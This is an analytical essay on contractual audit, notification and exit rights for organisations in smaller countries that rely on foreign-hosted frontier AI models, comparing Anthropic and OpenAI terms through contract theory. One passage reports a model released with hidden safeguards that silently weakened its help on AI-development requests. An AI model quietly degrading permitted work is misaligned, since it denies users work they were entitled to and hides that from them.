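# Audit, notification and exit rights in contracts for foreign frontier AI models

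## What a customer of a foreign AI model depends on, and the three rights it may ask for

Banks, hospitals and ministries around the world run services on artificial intelligence models that companies in another country build, host and update. Such a customer usually has no copy of the model. It sends text to someone else's computers and gets text back, and its legal rights come mostly from its contract. The three contractual rights that matter most to it are the right to inspect the supplier (an audit right), the right to be told in time about incidents and changes (a notification right), and the right to leave without its own service collapsing (an exit right). All three are familiar from older outsourcing contracts, but it is much less clear whether they work for an AI model, and for a customer in a small or poor country.

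A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The provider is the company that develops the model and sells access to it, directly or through a cloud company. The deployer, or customer, is the organisation that uses the model in its own work. The home state is the country whose government can give the provider binding orders, which for most frontier models is the United States or China. In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) call the position of every other state, which depends structurally on one or both of these countries, the "N-2 problem". Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a rough measure of the gap in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*: the United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, China about 15 percent and everyone else 10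 percent. He adds that the count probably understates China's capacity.

### One request, from a bank to a model and back

An imaginary bank in Cape Town lets people dispute card payments by chatting with an assistant on its website. The bank built the website, but the assistant runs on Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic. The bank pays for Claude through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS rents out models through a service called Bedrock, which it opened to its Cape Town region (a cluster of data centres) in November 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available in additional Regions* (2025).

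When someone types a question, the bank's application adds standing instructions and the records the model will need, such as the last ten payments. It then sends it all to Bedrock with a key that identifies the bank's account. Up to this point the bank controls everything, so it can rewrite the instructions, log the exchange or switch the assistant off.

Bedrock checks the key and chooses where to run the request, which may be outside South Africa. If the bank has chosen "global" routing, AWS may process the request in supported commercial regions worldwide, while the log entries stay in Cape Town. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* puts the saving from global routing at about 10 percent compared with routing inside one geography. The bank can forbid global routing, but a rule that blocks one named region does not catch it, because AWS labels the destination "unspecified" when it checks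 the rule.

At the destination, AWS runs the model in accounts that the model's maker cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic still requires that humans be able to review what customers send to its Fable models, the most capable it sells to the general public, and AWS does the reviewing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS therefore keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and blocks requests from any account that has not agreed to this. It stores the text wherever the request ran, so details of a Cape Town card payment can stay in a data centre abroad for a month.

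AWS can also suspend the bank's access. If its automated checks suggest misuse, AWS emails the address on the account, and it may suspend a customer that breaks the terms or does not reply, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, so the bank could lose access by missing an email. If the request succeeds, Bedrock returns the answer to the bank's application, and the bank can check it or pass it to a member of staff before the end user sees it.

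| Where the request is | Who can change the service | Who can keep a record | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's application | The bank | The bank | The bank |
| The bank's Bedrock account | AWS, and the bank through its settings | The bank and AWS | AWS, over a breach or an unanswered query |
| The servers that run the model | Anthropic, which supplies new versions and sets conditions, and AWS, which installs them | AWS, for up to 30 days with Fable models | AWS, or Anthropic by withdrawing the model |

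The US government can give orders to both companies in the table.

The chain is different when a customer buys Claude from Microsoft, which sells it through Foundry, a service on its Azure cloud. Anthropic runs the model itself, even when the machines are Microsoft's, and Microsoft supplies the login, the monitoring and the bill. Microsoft names Anthropic as the data processor and as the company responsible for the service-level agreement, the promise about uptime. When Anthropic's safety systems flag text on the Azure-hosted version, the text stays on Azure and Anthropic can review it there, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. So for the same model, the company that can read a customer's prompts is AWS if the customer buys through AWS and Anthropic if it buys through Microsoft.

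Foundry also lets customers pin Claude to only one area, the United States. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Reddit commenter whose client, a big Dutch bank, bars Claude on Foundry for this reason. This is a single anonymous comment, but Anthropic's documentation confirms the restriction. Microsoft does offer a European zone for the models it sells directly.

### How the service can change under the same name

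When a bank installs a program on its own machines, the program stays the same until someone at the bank replaces it. With ordinary cloud hosting, the program runs on someone else's machines, but the customer still controls it. With a hosted model, the provider or reseller controls the program too, and can change what it does without changing the product name.

The most obvious way a provider can change a model is to replace its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model produces. On Azure, a customer of OpenAI's models can let a deployment update automatically whenever a new version becomes the default. A deployment named "gpt-4o" then moves from the August 2024 version to the November 2024 one and keeps its name. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default and warns that behaviour may change. A customer can opt out to get more time for testing,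 but its deployment then stops working on the day the old version retires.

Filters are harder to keep track of. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, covering files, search results and connected databases as well as the typed question. When a request trips certain checks in Anthropic's own apps, the app reruns it on a less capable model and notifies the user. A hospital that has built its own software connects through the API, the interface for programs, where a blocked request is retried only if the hospital has set that up. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the blocked request returns code 200, the web's standard success code, with a field giving the reason it stopped, so software that checks only the code could mistake a refusal for an answer.

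In June 2026 Anthropic went further and released Fable 5 with safeguards that made the model less useful for requests about building advanced AI, without telling users when this happened. It disclosed the safeguards in a 319-page safety document, which Willison (2026) quoted the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Researchers complained, and within days Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible to users (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Few banks or hospitals build frontier models, so deployers lost little. But the episode shows that a provider can weaken a model's answers to selected requests without changing the model's name. Users learned of this from Anthropic's own document rather than by noticing it themselves, although they had only had the model for a day.

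Other changes are accidental. In August and early September 2025, three separate infrastructure faults at Anthropic intermittently worsened Claude's answers, as InfoQ (2025) reported. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got worse in March and April 2026 after engineers lowered a default setting for how long the model reasons, shipped a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and added a line to its standing instructions that capped the length of its replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line, but a broader set of tests later found a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the users' complaints at first, and the deletion bug took more than a week to find. The Claude Code changes did not affect the API, so a bank using the API would have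 noticed nothing. But Anthropic needed that long even with access to the weights, code and logs, and a customer who sees only inputs and outputs would be in a much worse position to find such a fault.

An open-weight model avoids most of this, because a customer can download the published weights and run the model on its own or rented machines. Microsoft offers a rental version, in which the weights sit on dedicated virtual machines and the customer manages them. The model then changes only when the customer changes it. But the customer takes on the running costs, the engineers and the safety work, and if it rents the machines from a foreign cloud company, that company can still turn them off. The "sovereign AI" packages that large US firms now market abroad also often rearrange a customer's dependencies without ending them, according to a CIO Dive report on work by Stanford's institute for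 human-centred AI. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions, and few customers sit at either end of it.

### Audit, notification and exit

An audit right lets the customer inspect the provider's systems, records or premises, or send someone else to do so. A clause might read, "Once a year, and after any serious incident, the customer or an auditor it appoints may examine the systems and records used to deliver the service." Suppliers with thousands of customers would rather not host thousands of inspections, so they tend to offer an assurance report instead. In it, an independent auditor describes the supplier's controls and says whether they worked. SOC 2 is the best-known kind. A bank can use such a report to check whether the supplier restricts access to its servers, but normally not whether the model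 gives correct answers about disputed card payments. An audit clause signed with a reseller may also cover only the reseller. On Foundry, for example, a customer who inspected only Microsoft would not be inspecting the company that operates the model.

A notification right obliges the provider to tell the customer about certain events within a set time. A clause might read, "The provider will report any security incident affecting the customer's data within 24 hours, and will give 60 days' notice before it changes the model, adds a subcontractor or withdraws the service." The clause's usefulness depends mostly on what counts as changing the model. New weights with a new version number clearly count, but a new filter or an extra sentence in the standing instructions does not unless the drafter included it. The Claude Code episode shows that one such sentence can lower quality.

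An exit right lets the customer end the service and obliges the provider to help it move: "The customer may leave on 30 days' notice. For six months afterwards the provider will keep the service running on the same terms, and it will then return the customer's data in a usable form and delete its copies." With a hosted model, the data may be the easiest thing to move. The bank has also fitted its instructions, tests and staff routines to one model's behavior, and no clause can transfer that fit to a competitor's model. The customer does not always choose when to move, because providers retire old versions on an announced schedule, a practice known as deprecation. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and commits in *Claude Fable 5* not to retire it before June 9, 2027. Foundry follows the same schedule, so Anthropic's retirement date also applies to customers who buy through Microsoft.

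### When a right is enforceable

A clause can look good on paper and fail in practice for quite different reasons. A right counts as enforceable when it is:

- granted, meaning that the contract contains it and that it binds the company able to perform it;
- usable, meaning that the customer can afford the fees, staff and travel it takes to exercise it;
- detectable, meaning that the customer would find out if the provider broke it;
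- remediable, meaning that a court, arbitrator or regulator within the customer's reach could make the provider comply or pay;
- able to survive an order from the home state.

If the bank has negotiated the 60-day notice clause, the right is granted, and it is usable because the bank only has to read an email. A breach is harder to detect. If the provider changes a filter without giving notice, the bank sees a few odd answers and has no ready way to tell a breach from the ordinary variation in a model's output. If it does detect the breach, it may have to sue in a foreign court over a loss smaller than the legal bill. The provider's home state can also make the promise impossible to keep. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US export-control directive led the company to disable two models for all customers in June 2026,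 on the day the directive arrived.

An audit right tends to fail because of its cost. A customer can easily tell when a provider has breached the contract by refusing to admit the auditor, but the inspection may cost more than a small customer spends on the model in a year. Recording which condition a right fails is useful because a right that partly fails can still have value. For example, an exit clause that no provider could honour under a government ban still helps when the price doubles.

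### Small spending, weak regulators and governments without influence

The customers of most concern are in low- and middle-income countries, or in rich countries whose home market is too small for a provider to write special terms for it. These customers may have any of three handicaps, which do not always occur together.

One handicap is small spending. Providers and cloud companies reserve some concessions for particular customers. AWS exempts customers from the 30-day storage of Fable prompts only if they qualify for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards program, and only until the end of 2026. On Azure, a customer that wants Microsoft to stop storing prompts for abuse monitoring has to apply for approval, which typically requires a managed enterprise agreement, according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A, a support forum. This handicap affects a village clinic in Norway as much as one in Malawi.

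A customer also has less bargaining power if its domestic regulator is weak. When a financial supervisor can require every bank to have audit rights, a bank's negotiator can tell the supplier that the law demands them, and the supplier hears the same from every other bank. If the supervisor has few staff or no rules on the subject, each bank argues alone. Even a wealthy international bank with a branch in such a country may get no help from local law.

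The last is a government without influence over the home state, and wealth helps such a government surprisingly little. Singapore is rich and has moved quickly on AI, yet the June directive covered its citizens along with all other foreign nationals. In The Straits Times' *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026), Roy Ka-Wei Lee describes a bank, insurer, clinic or government agency whose chatbot seems to work smoothly until the foreign model behind it changes or disappears, and remarks that "access is not the same as control". Lee advises designing important services so that another model can take over, with regional open-weight models such as Singapore's SEA-LION as a fallback.

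These three problems need different solutions. Ten hospitals that each spend little can gain bargaining power by buying together, and a parliament can give its bank supervisor powers and staff, but neither step would have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026.

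## What theories of contract predict about weak buyers

Economists developed contract theory with factories, mines and parts suppliers in mind. Much of it also applies to the bank in Cape Town, because it deals with buyers who must sign before they know what will go wrong.

### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, starts from the premise that people try to plan rationally but cannot think of everything, so all complex contracts are incomplete. Contracts for AI models are an extreme case. A careful lawyer could list new weights, new filters and new subcontractors in a notice clause, but would probably not have thought of the reasoning setting that helped make Claude Code worse.

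Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, argues that the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open about its use, and calls this power the residual control right. His example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can say in advance which of many impurities will matter. Ten years later the problem turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract does not forbid it. Hauling coal from elsewhere would cost the plant even more, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, a problem economists call hold-up.

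In the bank's case the provider owns the model, so it decides on any change the contract does not cover. The bank's position also weakens after it signs. Williamson describes how a buyer may start with many bidders and end up with few, once it has made investments that lose value with any other supplier. Some of these investments are visible at the start, but others build up through learning on the job, such as the bank's tested instructions and its staff's sense of when to distrust an answer.

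The comparison with coal overstates the bank's bargaining power, because the mine needs the power plant as a customer, whereas a large model provider would lose little if one small bank left. The provider is also unlikely to bargain with that bank over the price of undoing a change. More often, it will make whatever change suits its costs, its safety policy or its larger customers, and leave the bank to adapt. Some of that freedom is good for customers too, since a provider that needed everyone's consent could not fix a dangerous fault overnight.

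Hart describes two defences. The first is to build the power plant at an equal distance from several mines, which raises transport costs but leaves the plant a choice of suppliers. The bank can do the same by keeping its application working on two models and paying for the extra testing. The second is to buy the mine. A small bank can't buy Anthropic, but it can control its own copy of an open-weight model. Hart adds that buying the mine would be worth little if its manager were irreplaceable. The same limit applies to open weights, because the bank gets the current model without the people who can make the next one.

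According to an article on VoxEU, Hart has largely abandoned his theory in his recent work because of an argument by two other Nobel laureates, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Roughly, they showed that parties who can foresee how much money is at stake can sometimes contract around their inability to describe the events that will cause the loss. This suggests that the bank need not list every possible filter if its contract lets it leave without penalty whenever the error rate on an agreed set of test questions exceeds 5 percent.

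The bank could still lose such a clause in later bargaining. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Moore and Hart (1988) found that the parties' freedom to replace a contract with a new one severely limits what a built-in procedure for revising its terms can do. A provider that dislikes the 5 percent clause can insist on new terms for its next model, and by then the bank may have no other provider to turn to.

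### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers can respond when a product gets worse. They can stop buying it, which he called exit, or complain and press for improvement, which he called voice. Exit is usually easier, because complaining takes time and effort and may achieve nothing.

A customer who cannot leave has more reason to complain, but the supplier has less reason to respond because it keeps the revenue either way. An exit right therefore helps support the audit and notification rights. If a bank can move to another model in a month, a supplier that refuses its audit request risks losing sales, but that risk is small if moving would take two years.

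Even if a small customer can credibly threaten to leave, the provider stands to lose only that customer's account, and lower switching costs do not change this. Voice can work for small customers when many of them complain in public about the same thing, as researchers did over the hidden safeguards in Fable 5, but that product was brand new and had competitors. A hospital whose assistant has begun to refuse questions about one rare drug has a less newsworthy complaint and fewer allies.

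Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. He noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about service, and would have put the most pressure on the railway's managers, had switched to trucks. Something similar could happen with AI contracts if the largest customers negotiate private terms. They would have no further reason to fight for better standard terms, and the small customers left with those terms would lose their strongest allies.

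### When a threat to sue is believable

A customer that can neither leave nor persuade the provider still has a legal claim. The claim is worth pursuing if

p × min(L, C) > K

where p is the chance of winning, L the loss the customer could recover, C the contract's cap on liability, and K the cost of pursuing the claim. The expression min(L, C) means the smaller of the two, since the customer cannot collect more than the cap however much it has lost.

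Suppose a provider changes a filter without the promised notice, and the bank spends $200,000 on refunds and overtime before it finds the cause. The contract caps liability at one year's fees, here $60,000. The bank has a 60 percent chance of winning, and arbitration abroad would cost it $80,000. The claim is then worth 0.6 × $60,000, or $36,000, which is less than half of what it costs to bring. Without the cap it would be worth $120,000 and the bank should go ahead. (These figures are invented, and what providers' contracts really say about caps is a separate matter.)

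Each term tends to be worse for a small buyer:

- p is low because the provider holds the logs, and the bank must prove from outside that something changed and caused the loss.
- L depends on which right the provider broke. A failed exit can stop a service and cost a great deal. Late notice costs only what earlier notice would have saved. A refused audit may cause no provable loss at all, so a claim for damages over it can be worth almost nothing even if the bank is certain to win.
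- C shrinks with the customer if the contract ties it to fees.
- K hardly shrinks, because foreign lawyers and technical experts charge much the same for a small dispute as for a middling one.

With the same odds and costs, suing would make sense for the bank only if the cap were above about $133,000. *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (Bebchuk 1996) calls suits that cost more than they are likely to bring in "negative-expected-value" suits. A suit can fall into this category because the claim is weak or, as Bebchuk notes elsewhere, because the likely award is small compared with the costs. A small deployer can easily have a strong claim with a likely award too small to justify the costs of suing.

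Whether a lawsuit is worthwhile also depends on who pays the legal costs. *Suit, Settlement, and Trial* (Shavell 1982) compares the American system, in which each side pays its own costs, with the British one, in which the loser pays both sides' costs. The inequality above assumes the American system. Under that system, the bank should not sue even if it is sure to win, because it would spend $80,000 to collect $60,000. Under the British system, if the provider also spends $80,000, the bank gains on average when its chance of winning is above about 73 percent. But it would risk losing $160,000 to gain $60,000, and few small organisations would want to justify that risk to their board.

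Bebchuk's 1996 paper shows that a small claimant's threat to sue can be believable even when the whole suit would cost more than the claim is worth, because the costs come in stages. Suppose each side would spend its $80,000 in four steps of $20,000. At the last step, the bank would be spending $20,000 to pursue a claim worth $36,000, so it would continue, and the provider would rather settle. Both sides can foresee this at each earlier step, so the threat is believable from the start. If they bargain as equals, the provider should offer about $36,000 at the beginning. A provider with thousands of customers may still refuse, to discourage other customers from suing, and the bank needs enough cash to make its threat to continue believable. A settlement would also give the bank money rather than the inspection or notice it wanted.

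### Orders from the provider's own government

Winning in court would not help a buyer much if the provider's government had forbidden the provider to perform the contract. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments gain this kind of power over foreigners. Networks of trade, payments and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where others already are and because large operators have lower costs. A government with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it or cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

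Their history of SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, shows a risk of building a shared alternative. In the 1970s a New York bank, later renamed Citibank, was developing its own messaging system. Other American banks and European banks worried about depending on it, so they built SWIFT as a cooperative and put its headquarters near Brussels. By 2016 SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks no longer had to depend on one competitor's system, but SWIFT had become a hub that the United States and its allies, acting together, could use to shut other countries out.

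To use a hub, a government needs jurisdiction over it and laws and agencies that let it act on that jurisdiction. Farrell and Newman judged in 2019 that the United States lacked the laws and agencies to cut other states off from the internet, but they warned that domestic institutions can change when a government perceives a new threat. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 shows that the United States can now use export-control law to cut other states off from hosted AI models.

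Farrell and Newman's theory fits AI models imperfectly. A bank gains from SWIFT because other banks use it, but it gains little when other banks use the same AI model. Few companies supply frontier models, mainly because they are expensive to build and run. The theory does not apply to commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure, and open-weight models running on local machines come closer to that description than hosted models do. The large clouds that resell models look much more like the hubs the theory describes.

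A contract between the bank and its provider cannot remove this power, because the government is not a party to it. A provider that receives a lawful order from its home government will generally obey it and pay the bank whatever the contract requires, unless the contract excuses it from paying. Courts in the provider's home state are unlikely to order it to break the law there. A South African court might award damages but could not restore the bank's access to the model. If the order is a secret demand for data, the provider may not be free to tell the bank.

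The contract can still settle who bears the cost, and it can require preparations in advance. Weekly exports of the bank's data, or a fallback model already installed and tested, remain useful after an order arrives, but a promise of six months' continued service does not.

The government may not have to give an order. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The government could therefore use the bank's service as leverage in a tariff dispute that does not involve the bank.

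### Two positions and what each predicts

On one view, buyers can discipline providers through procurement. Supporters can cite Williamson (1985), who argues in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* that businesses govern their contracts mainly through private arrangements. In a later lecture, he lists some of these arrangements, including reputation, disclosure of information, auditing and specialised ways of settling disputes. A supplier may accept them willingly, because buyers who feel safe will invest more in its product. A buyer has the best chance of securing such terms before it signs, while several providers are still competing for its business.

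Pooling also helps. If three banks suffer the same breach and can share one case at the same $80,000, their combined claims are worth $108,000 and the threat becomes believable. Sharing an audit also lowers each customer's cost, because the auditor's fee does not triple when three customers read the report. But members of a pool still have to agree on a supplier and on who pays. Reputation deters breaches only if other customers can find out about them.

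The opposing view is that only public law or domestic capability can protect weak buyers. A regulator can spare each bank from negotiating its clauses alone, and it can investigate without considering whether a fine will cover its legal costs. Domestic capability means having local models, machines and engineers good enough to take over from the foreign provider. A small country's law may lead a provider to leave rather than comply, and it cannot cancel an order from the US or Chinese government. Domestic capability can keep a service running despite such an order, but it is expensive and the local model may be worse.

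| Right | If procurement can discipline providers | If only public law or domestic capability can |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Small customers obtain inspections by pooling, even where regulators are weak | Inspection rights appear mainly in regulated sectors, and other customers get a general assurance report |
| Notification | Rival providers compete by promising longer notice of more kinds of change, and mostly keep their promises | Providers promise the notice that suits them or that the law requires, and unannounced changes cost them little |
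| Exit | Customers switch often enough that providers improve terms to keep them | Customers stay until regulators lower the cost of moving or a usable local or open-weight model appears |

Both views predict that a large bank in a rich country will get good terms, so such a bank can't show which view is right. A small customer under a weak regulator is a much better test, as is a comparison between a bank and a retailer that spend the same amount in the same country. A provider may also write a clause to satisfy European bank regulators and then give it to every customer, because one standard contract is cheaper to manage than several. A clinic in Malawi would then have a right that neither it nor its government had negotiated. If the clause appeared soon after the European rule, the timing would be evidence that public law produced it, even if it looked like ordinary good service.

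## What the providers' published contracts grant

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish standard terms that apply to every business customer that has not negotiated a different contract. A customer accepts them by clicking a button or starting to use the service. A clinic in Malawi and a bank in Frankfurt therefore accept nearly the same terms, but some clauses give the bank more than the clinic because they refer to local law or depend on the customer's address.

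Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bind only customers who buy from Anthropic directly. According to Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?*, anyone who uses Claude through another company's platform comes under that platform's terms. The Cape Town bank would have to check its contract with AWS.

The current OpenAI Services Agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. Much of the wording is identical in the May 2025 version and in one that the US government's purchasing agency approved for federal buyers in April 2026, so the current version very probably contains that wording too. The table marks the points that rest on the 2025 text alone.

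| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | No clause in the Commercial Terms; Anthropic offers assurance reports | Assurance reports once a year; inspection only where data protection law requires it |
| Notice of model change | No clause; a separate web page promises at least 60 days before a model retires | Email if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do |
| Notice of incidents | No clause in the Commercial Terms; a separate addendum covers personal data | "Without undue delay", for breaches of personal data |
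| Suspension | For attacks, suspected misuse, legal bans, higher costs or a vendor's withdrawal, all without liability | For legal requirements, breach of contract or a security emergency |
| Termination | Anthropic: 30 days' notice, or none if the law forbids the service. Customer: any time | Either side: uncured breach or insolvency (2025 text). Customer: also after a harmful update |
| Help on leaving | None | Return or deletion of personal data |
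| Liability cap | Fees paid in the last 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Law and place of dispute | Irish law and Dublin for the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK; Californian law and San Francisco for everyone else | Irish or Californian law on the same split; arbitration by video, phone or in writing, or in San Francisco (2025 text) |

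### Anthropic's terms, clause by clause

Clause I.2 lets the customer end the contract at any time. Anthropic can also end it without giving a reason, but must give 30 days' notice. The freedom to leave at once is useful to a customer that is only trying Claude out. It is of little use to a hospital that has built its routines around the model, and 30 days is a short time to replace it. The contract doesn't oblige Anthropic to help with the move or to keep the service running during it, and under clause I.4 access stops when the contract ends.

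Anthropic can terminate immediately, without waiting the 30 days, if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the law prohibits it from serving the customer. It does not need a court ruling or an order that names the customer, so a cautious reading of a new export rule could be enough.

Anthropic rarely needs to terminate a customer's contract, though, because clause I.3 allows it to suspend all or part of the service on much wider grounds. These include a legal prohibition, a risk to the service or an attack on it, and the withdrawal by one of Anthropic's own vendors of something the service needs. Anthropic may also suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer, or any of the customer's own users, is breaking its rules, so a single borrower who misuses a lender's chatbot could give Anthropic grounds to suspend the lender.

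Anthropic may suspend service to a customer if providing it "would result in a material increase in the cost". A buyer's lawyer would probably flag this ground for suspension first. The phrase shares a sub-clause with the legal prohibition, so Anthropic might mean only the cost of complying with new laws, but the wording has no such limit.

Anthropic promises "reasonable efforts" to give written notice of a suspension and to restore service once the cause is gone. It does not promise to give notice before the suspension starts. The clause sets no limit on how long a suspension can last, so one could outlast the 30 days the customer would have had under an ordinary termination. The clause also rules out any liability for losses that a suspension causes.

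For other breaches, clause L.3 caps what either side can recover at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a customer that signed up three months ago can recover at most three months' fees. The clause also excludes some types of loss entirely, including lost profits, lost revenue, lost data and the cost of buying a substitute. The only exception is for the indemnities, under which each side covers certain claims by outsiders, such as a copyright holder who sues over the model's output. Under clause L.2, Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and "as available" and doesn't promise that it will run without interruption, so an ordinary outage is unlikely to breach the contract.

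Clause M.3 lets Anthropic change the terms on 30 days' notice, or immediately if the change responds to a law. It only has to post the new terms on its website, although its legal page also promises customers an email. Any other amendment needs both parties' signatures. Moore and Hart were concerned with contracts that two parties can agree to replace, whereas Anthropic can replace these terms without the customer's agreement. It can also change its prices this way, and a new rate applies 30 days after Anthropic posts it.

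Courts often read an unclear clause against whoever wrote it, which helps customers who had no say in the drafting. Clause M.6 is meant to remove that advantage by treating neither party as the drafter. This could matter for the cost clause, for example.

The parties must first spend 45 days trying to settle a dispute informally. After that, a single arbitrator decides it in English. For customers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, the arbitrator sits in Dublin and applies Irish law. All other customers, whether a bank in Singapore or a clinic in Malawi, must arbitrate in San Francisco under Californian law. All customers give up the right to take part in class actions.

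The most dependable right applies when a court or agency demands a customer's data. Anthropic must tell the customer promptly and help it resist or narrow the demand, unless the law expressly forbids this. Customers in every country have this right, and using it costs them nothing unless they decide to contest the demand.

### Where OpenAI's agreement differs

OpenAI's contract requires the company to email the customer if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. A customer that chooses to leave gives 30 days' written notice. ConductAtlas quotes this exit clause from the version now in force.

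The clause depends on OpenAI recognising that it has made the service worse. Anthropic's tests did not at first show that the instruction had made Claude Code worse, and a provider in that position would see no reason to send an email. Five business days is also very little time for a hospital to test whether an update affects the answers to its own patients' questions.

Leaving can be expensive as well. Fees are non-refundable, and some customers commit to a minimum spend when they order. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, any unpaid part of that minimum is due as soon as the contract ends, unless the customer terminated "for cause". The agreement does not make clear whether leaving after a harmful update counts as cause. The federal version gives agencies a pro rata refund if OpenAI discontinues a service they contracted for, but the 2025 text for ordinary customers has no such provision.

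The 2025 text also treats customers differently depending on how they ordered. OpenAI can amend the agreement with 30 days' notice if it judges that the change materially affects the customer, and without notice otherwise. But except for changes the law requires, amendments do not apply to an order form that OpenAI and the customer both signed earlier. Customers who ordered through an automated page do not have this protection. Larger buyers are more likely to have a signed form, so smaller buyers are more likely to be exposed to amendments, even where nobody has negotiated a special clause.

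OpenAI promises more than Anthropic on some points. It warrants that its services will materially match their documentation, although it writes the documentation and can revise it. It must make reasonable efforts to give notice before suspending a customer, and in a security emergency it must try to keep the suspension narrow. Its contract has no clause excusing it from all liability for suspensions. The liability cap does not apply if a customer can prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

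### An audit right that depends on local law

Of the two companies' main published documents, clause 2.8 of OpenAI's data processing addendum comes closest to giving every customer an inspection right. OpenAI (2025) agrees there to "allow for and contribute to audits or inspections" by the customer or someone the customer appoints, but only "to the extent required by Data Protection Laws". The addendum defines these as the privacy and data protection laws that apply to OpenAI's handling of the customer's data.

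To use the clause, a customer must therefore show that such a law applies and that it requires the audit. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies that process personal data for others to allow audits, and OpenAI's wording follows the regulation's closely. A German hospital can cite the GDPR. Kenya has had a data protection statute since 2019, so a Kenyan customer can at least argue that its law requires the audit. If a customer's country has no such law and no foreign one applies, clause 2.8 gives it no right to an audit, or even to the written privacy and security policies that the clause also mentions, because the same condition covers both.

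OpenAI put a European-style audit clause into a contract for customers worldwide, but it left the content of the right to each customer's own law. A provider can therefore avoid managing several contracts without giving every customer the same protection, so small customers may not inherit the rights that European regulators won.

A customer that qualifies must sign a confidentiality agreement, pay the whole cost and disrupt OpenAI's business as little as possible. It may inspect no more than once a year, and only when necessary to confirm that OpenAI handles the customer's data as agreed. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its existing audit reports instead.

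The audit would also not cover most of what worries users of AI models, because the addendum defines "Customer Data" as personal data. An inspector could ask who at OpenAI can read a borrower's payslip, or whether OpenAI deleted it on time. But clause 2.8 gives no right to examine why the model began rejecting good loan applications, or whether OpenAI had changed a filter at the time.

Neither company's main terms give reasons against individual audits, but OpenAI's conditions suggest two concerns. Audits could be disruptive, which is a fair concern for a company with a very large number of customers, and an inspector might see other customers' data or OpenAI's own methods. OpenAI can also argue that the work has already been done. Its services agreement states that an independent auditor has evaluated its security policies and controls, and customers can request the latest reports once a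 year. These are sensible reasons for limiting inspections, but they do not explain the link to local law, because an inspection would be equally disruptive whether the inspector came from Nairobi or Munich.

The secrecy condition also makes it harder for customers to share an audit. Clause 2.8 makes the results of any audit, even one the customer paid for, OpenAI's confidential information. The services agreement lets a customer pass such information to its own staff, affiliates, contractors and agents who need it, but not to another customer. Three hospitals that wanted to split an auditor's fee would need OpenAI's consent before all three could read the report.

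Anthropic's Commercial Terms contain no audit clause. Anthropic offers SOC 2 Type II reports through its Trust & Compliance Center. For these reports, an auditor checks whether controls worked over a period of months, not just on one day. A small customer needs little more than the time to read such a report.

A customer can also test the model from outside. Anthropic makes each customer responsible for checking whether the answers suit the customer's purpose, so Anthropic plainly allows ordinary accuracy tests. But both companies forbid reverse engineering, and OpenAI's 2025 definition covers any attempt to discover the "underlying components" of its services. A test of whether OpenAI has secretly swapped one model for another might come close to meeting that definition.

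### Notice of breaches, new subcontractors and retirement

OpenAI's duty to report data breaches depends less on local law than its audit clause does. OpenAI must tell the customer "without undue delay" after it becomes aware of a breach of personal data, and the clause does not limit this duty with the words "to the extent required". Local law still affects the duty because OpenAI defines personal data according to whatever data protection law applies. The clause sets no deadline in hours, so when a customer's regulator expects a report within a day, OpenAI could comply with the contract and still tell the customer too late.

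OpenAI need not report a failure as a breach if no personal data is exposed. This would exclude a fault that makes the model give wrong answers about interest rates for two weeks. The notice clause for updates would not cover the fault either, because it concerns deliberate changes.

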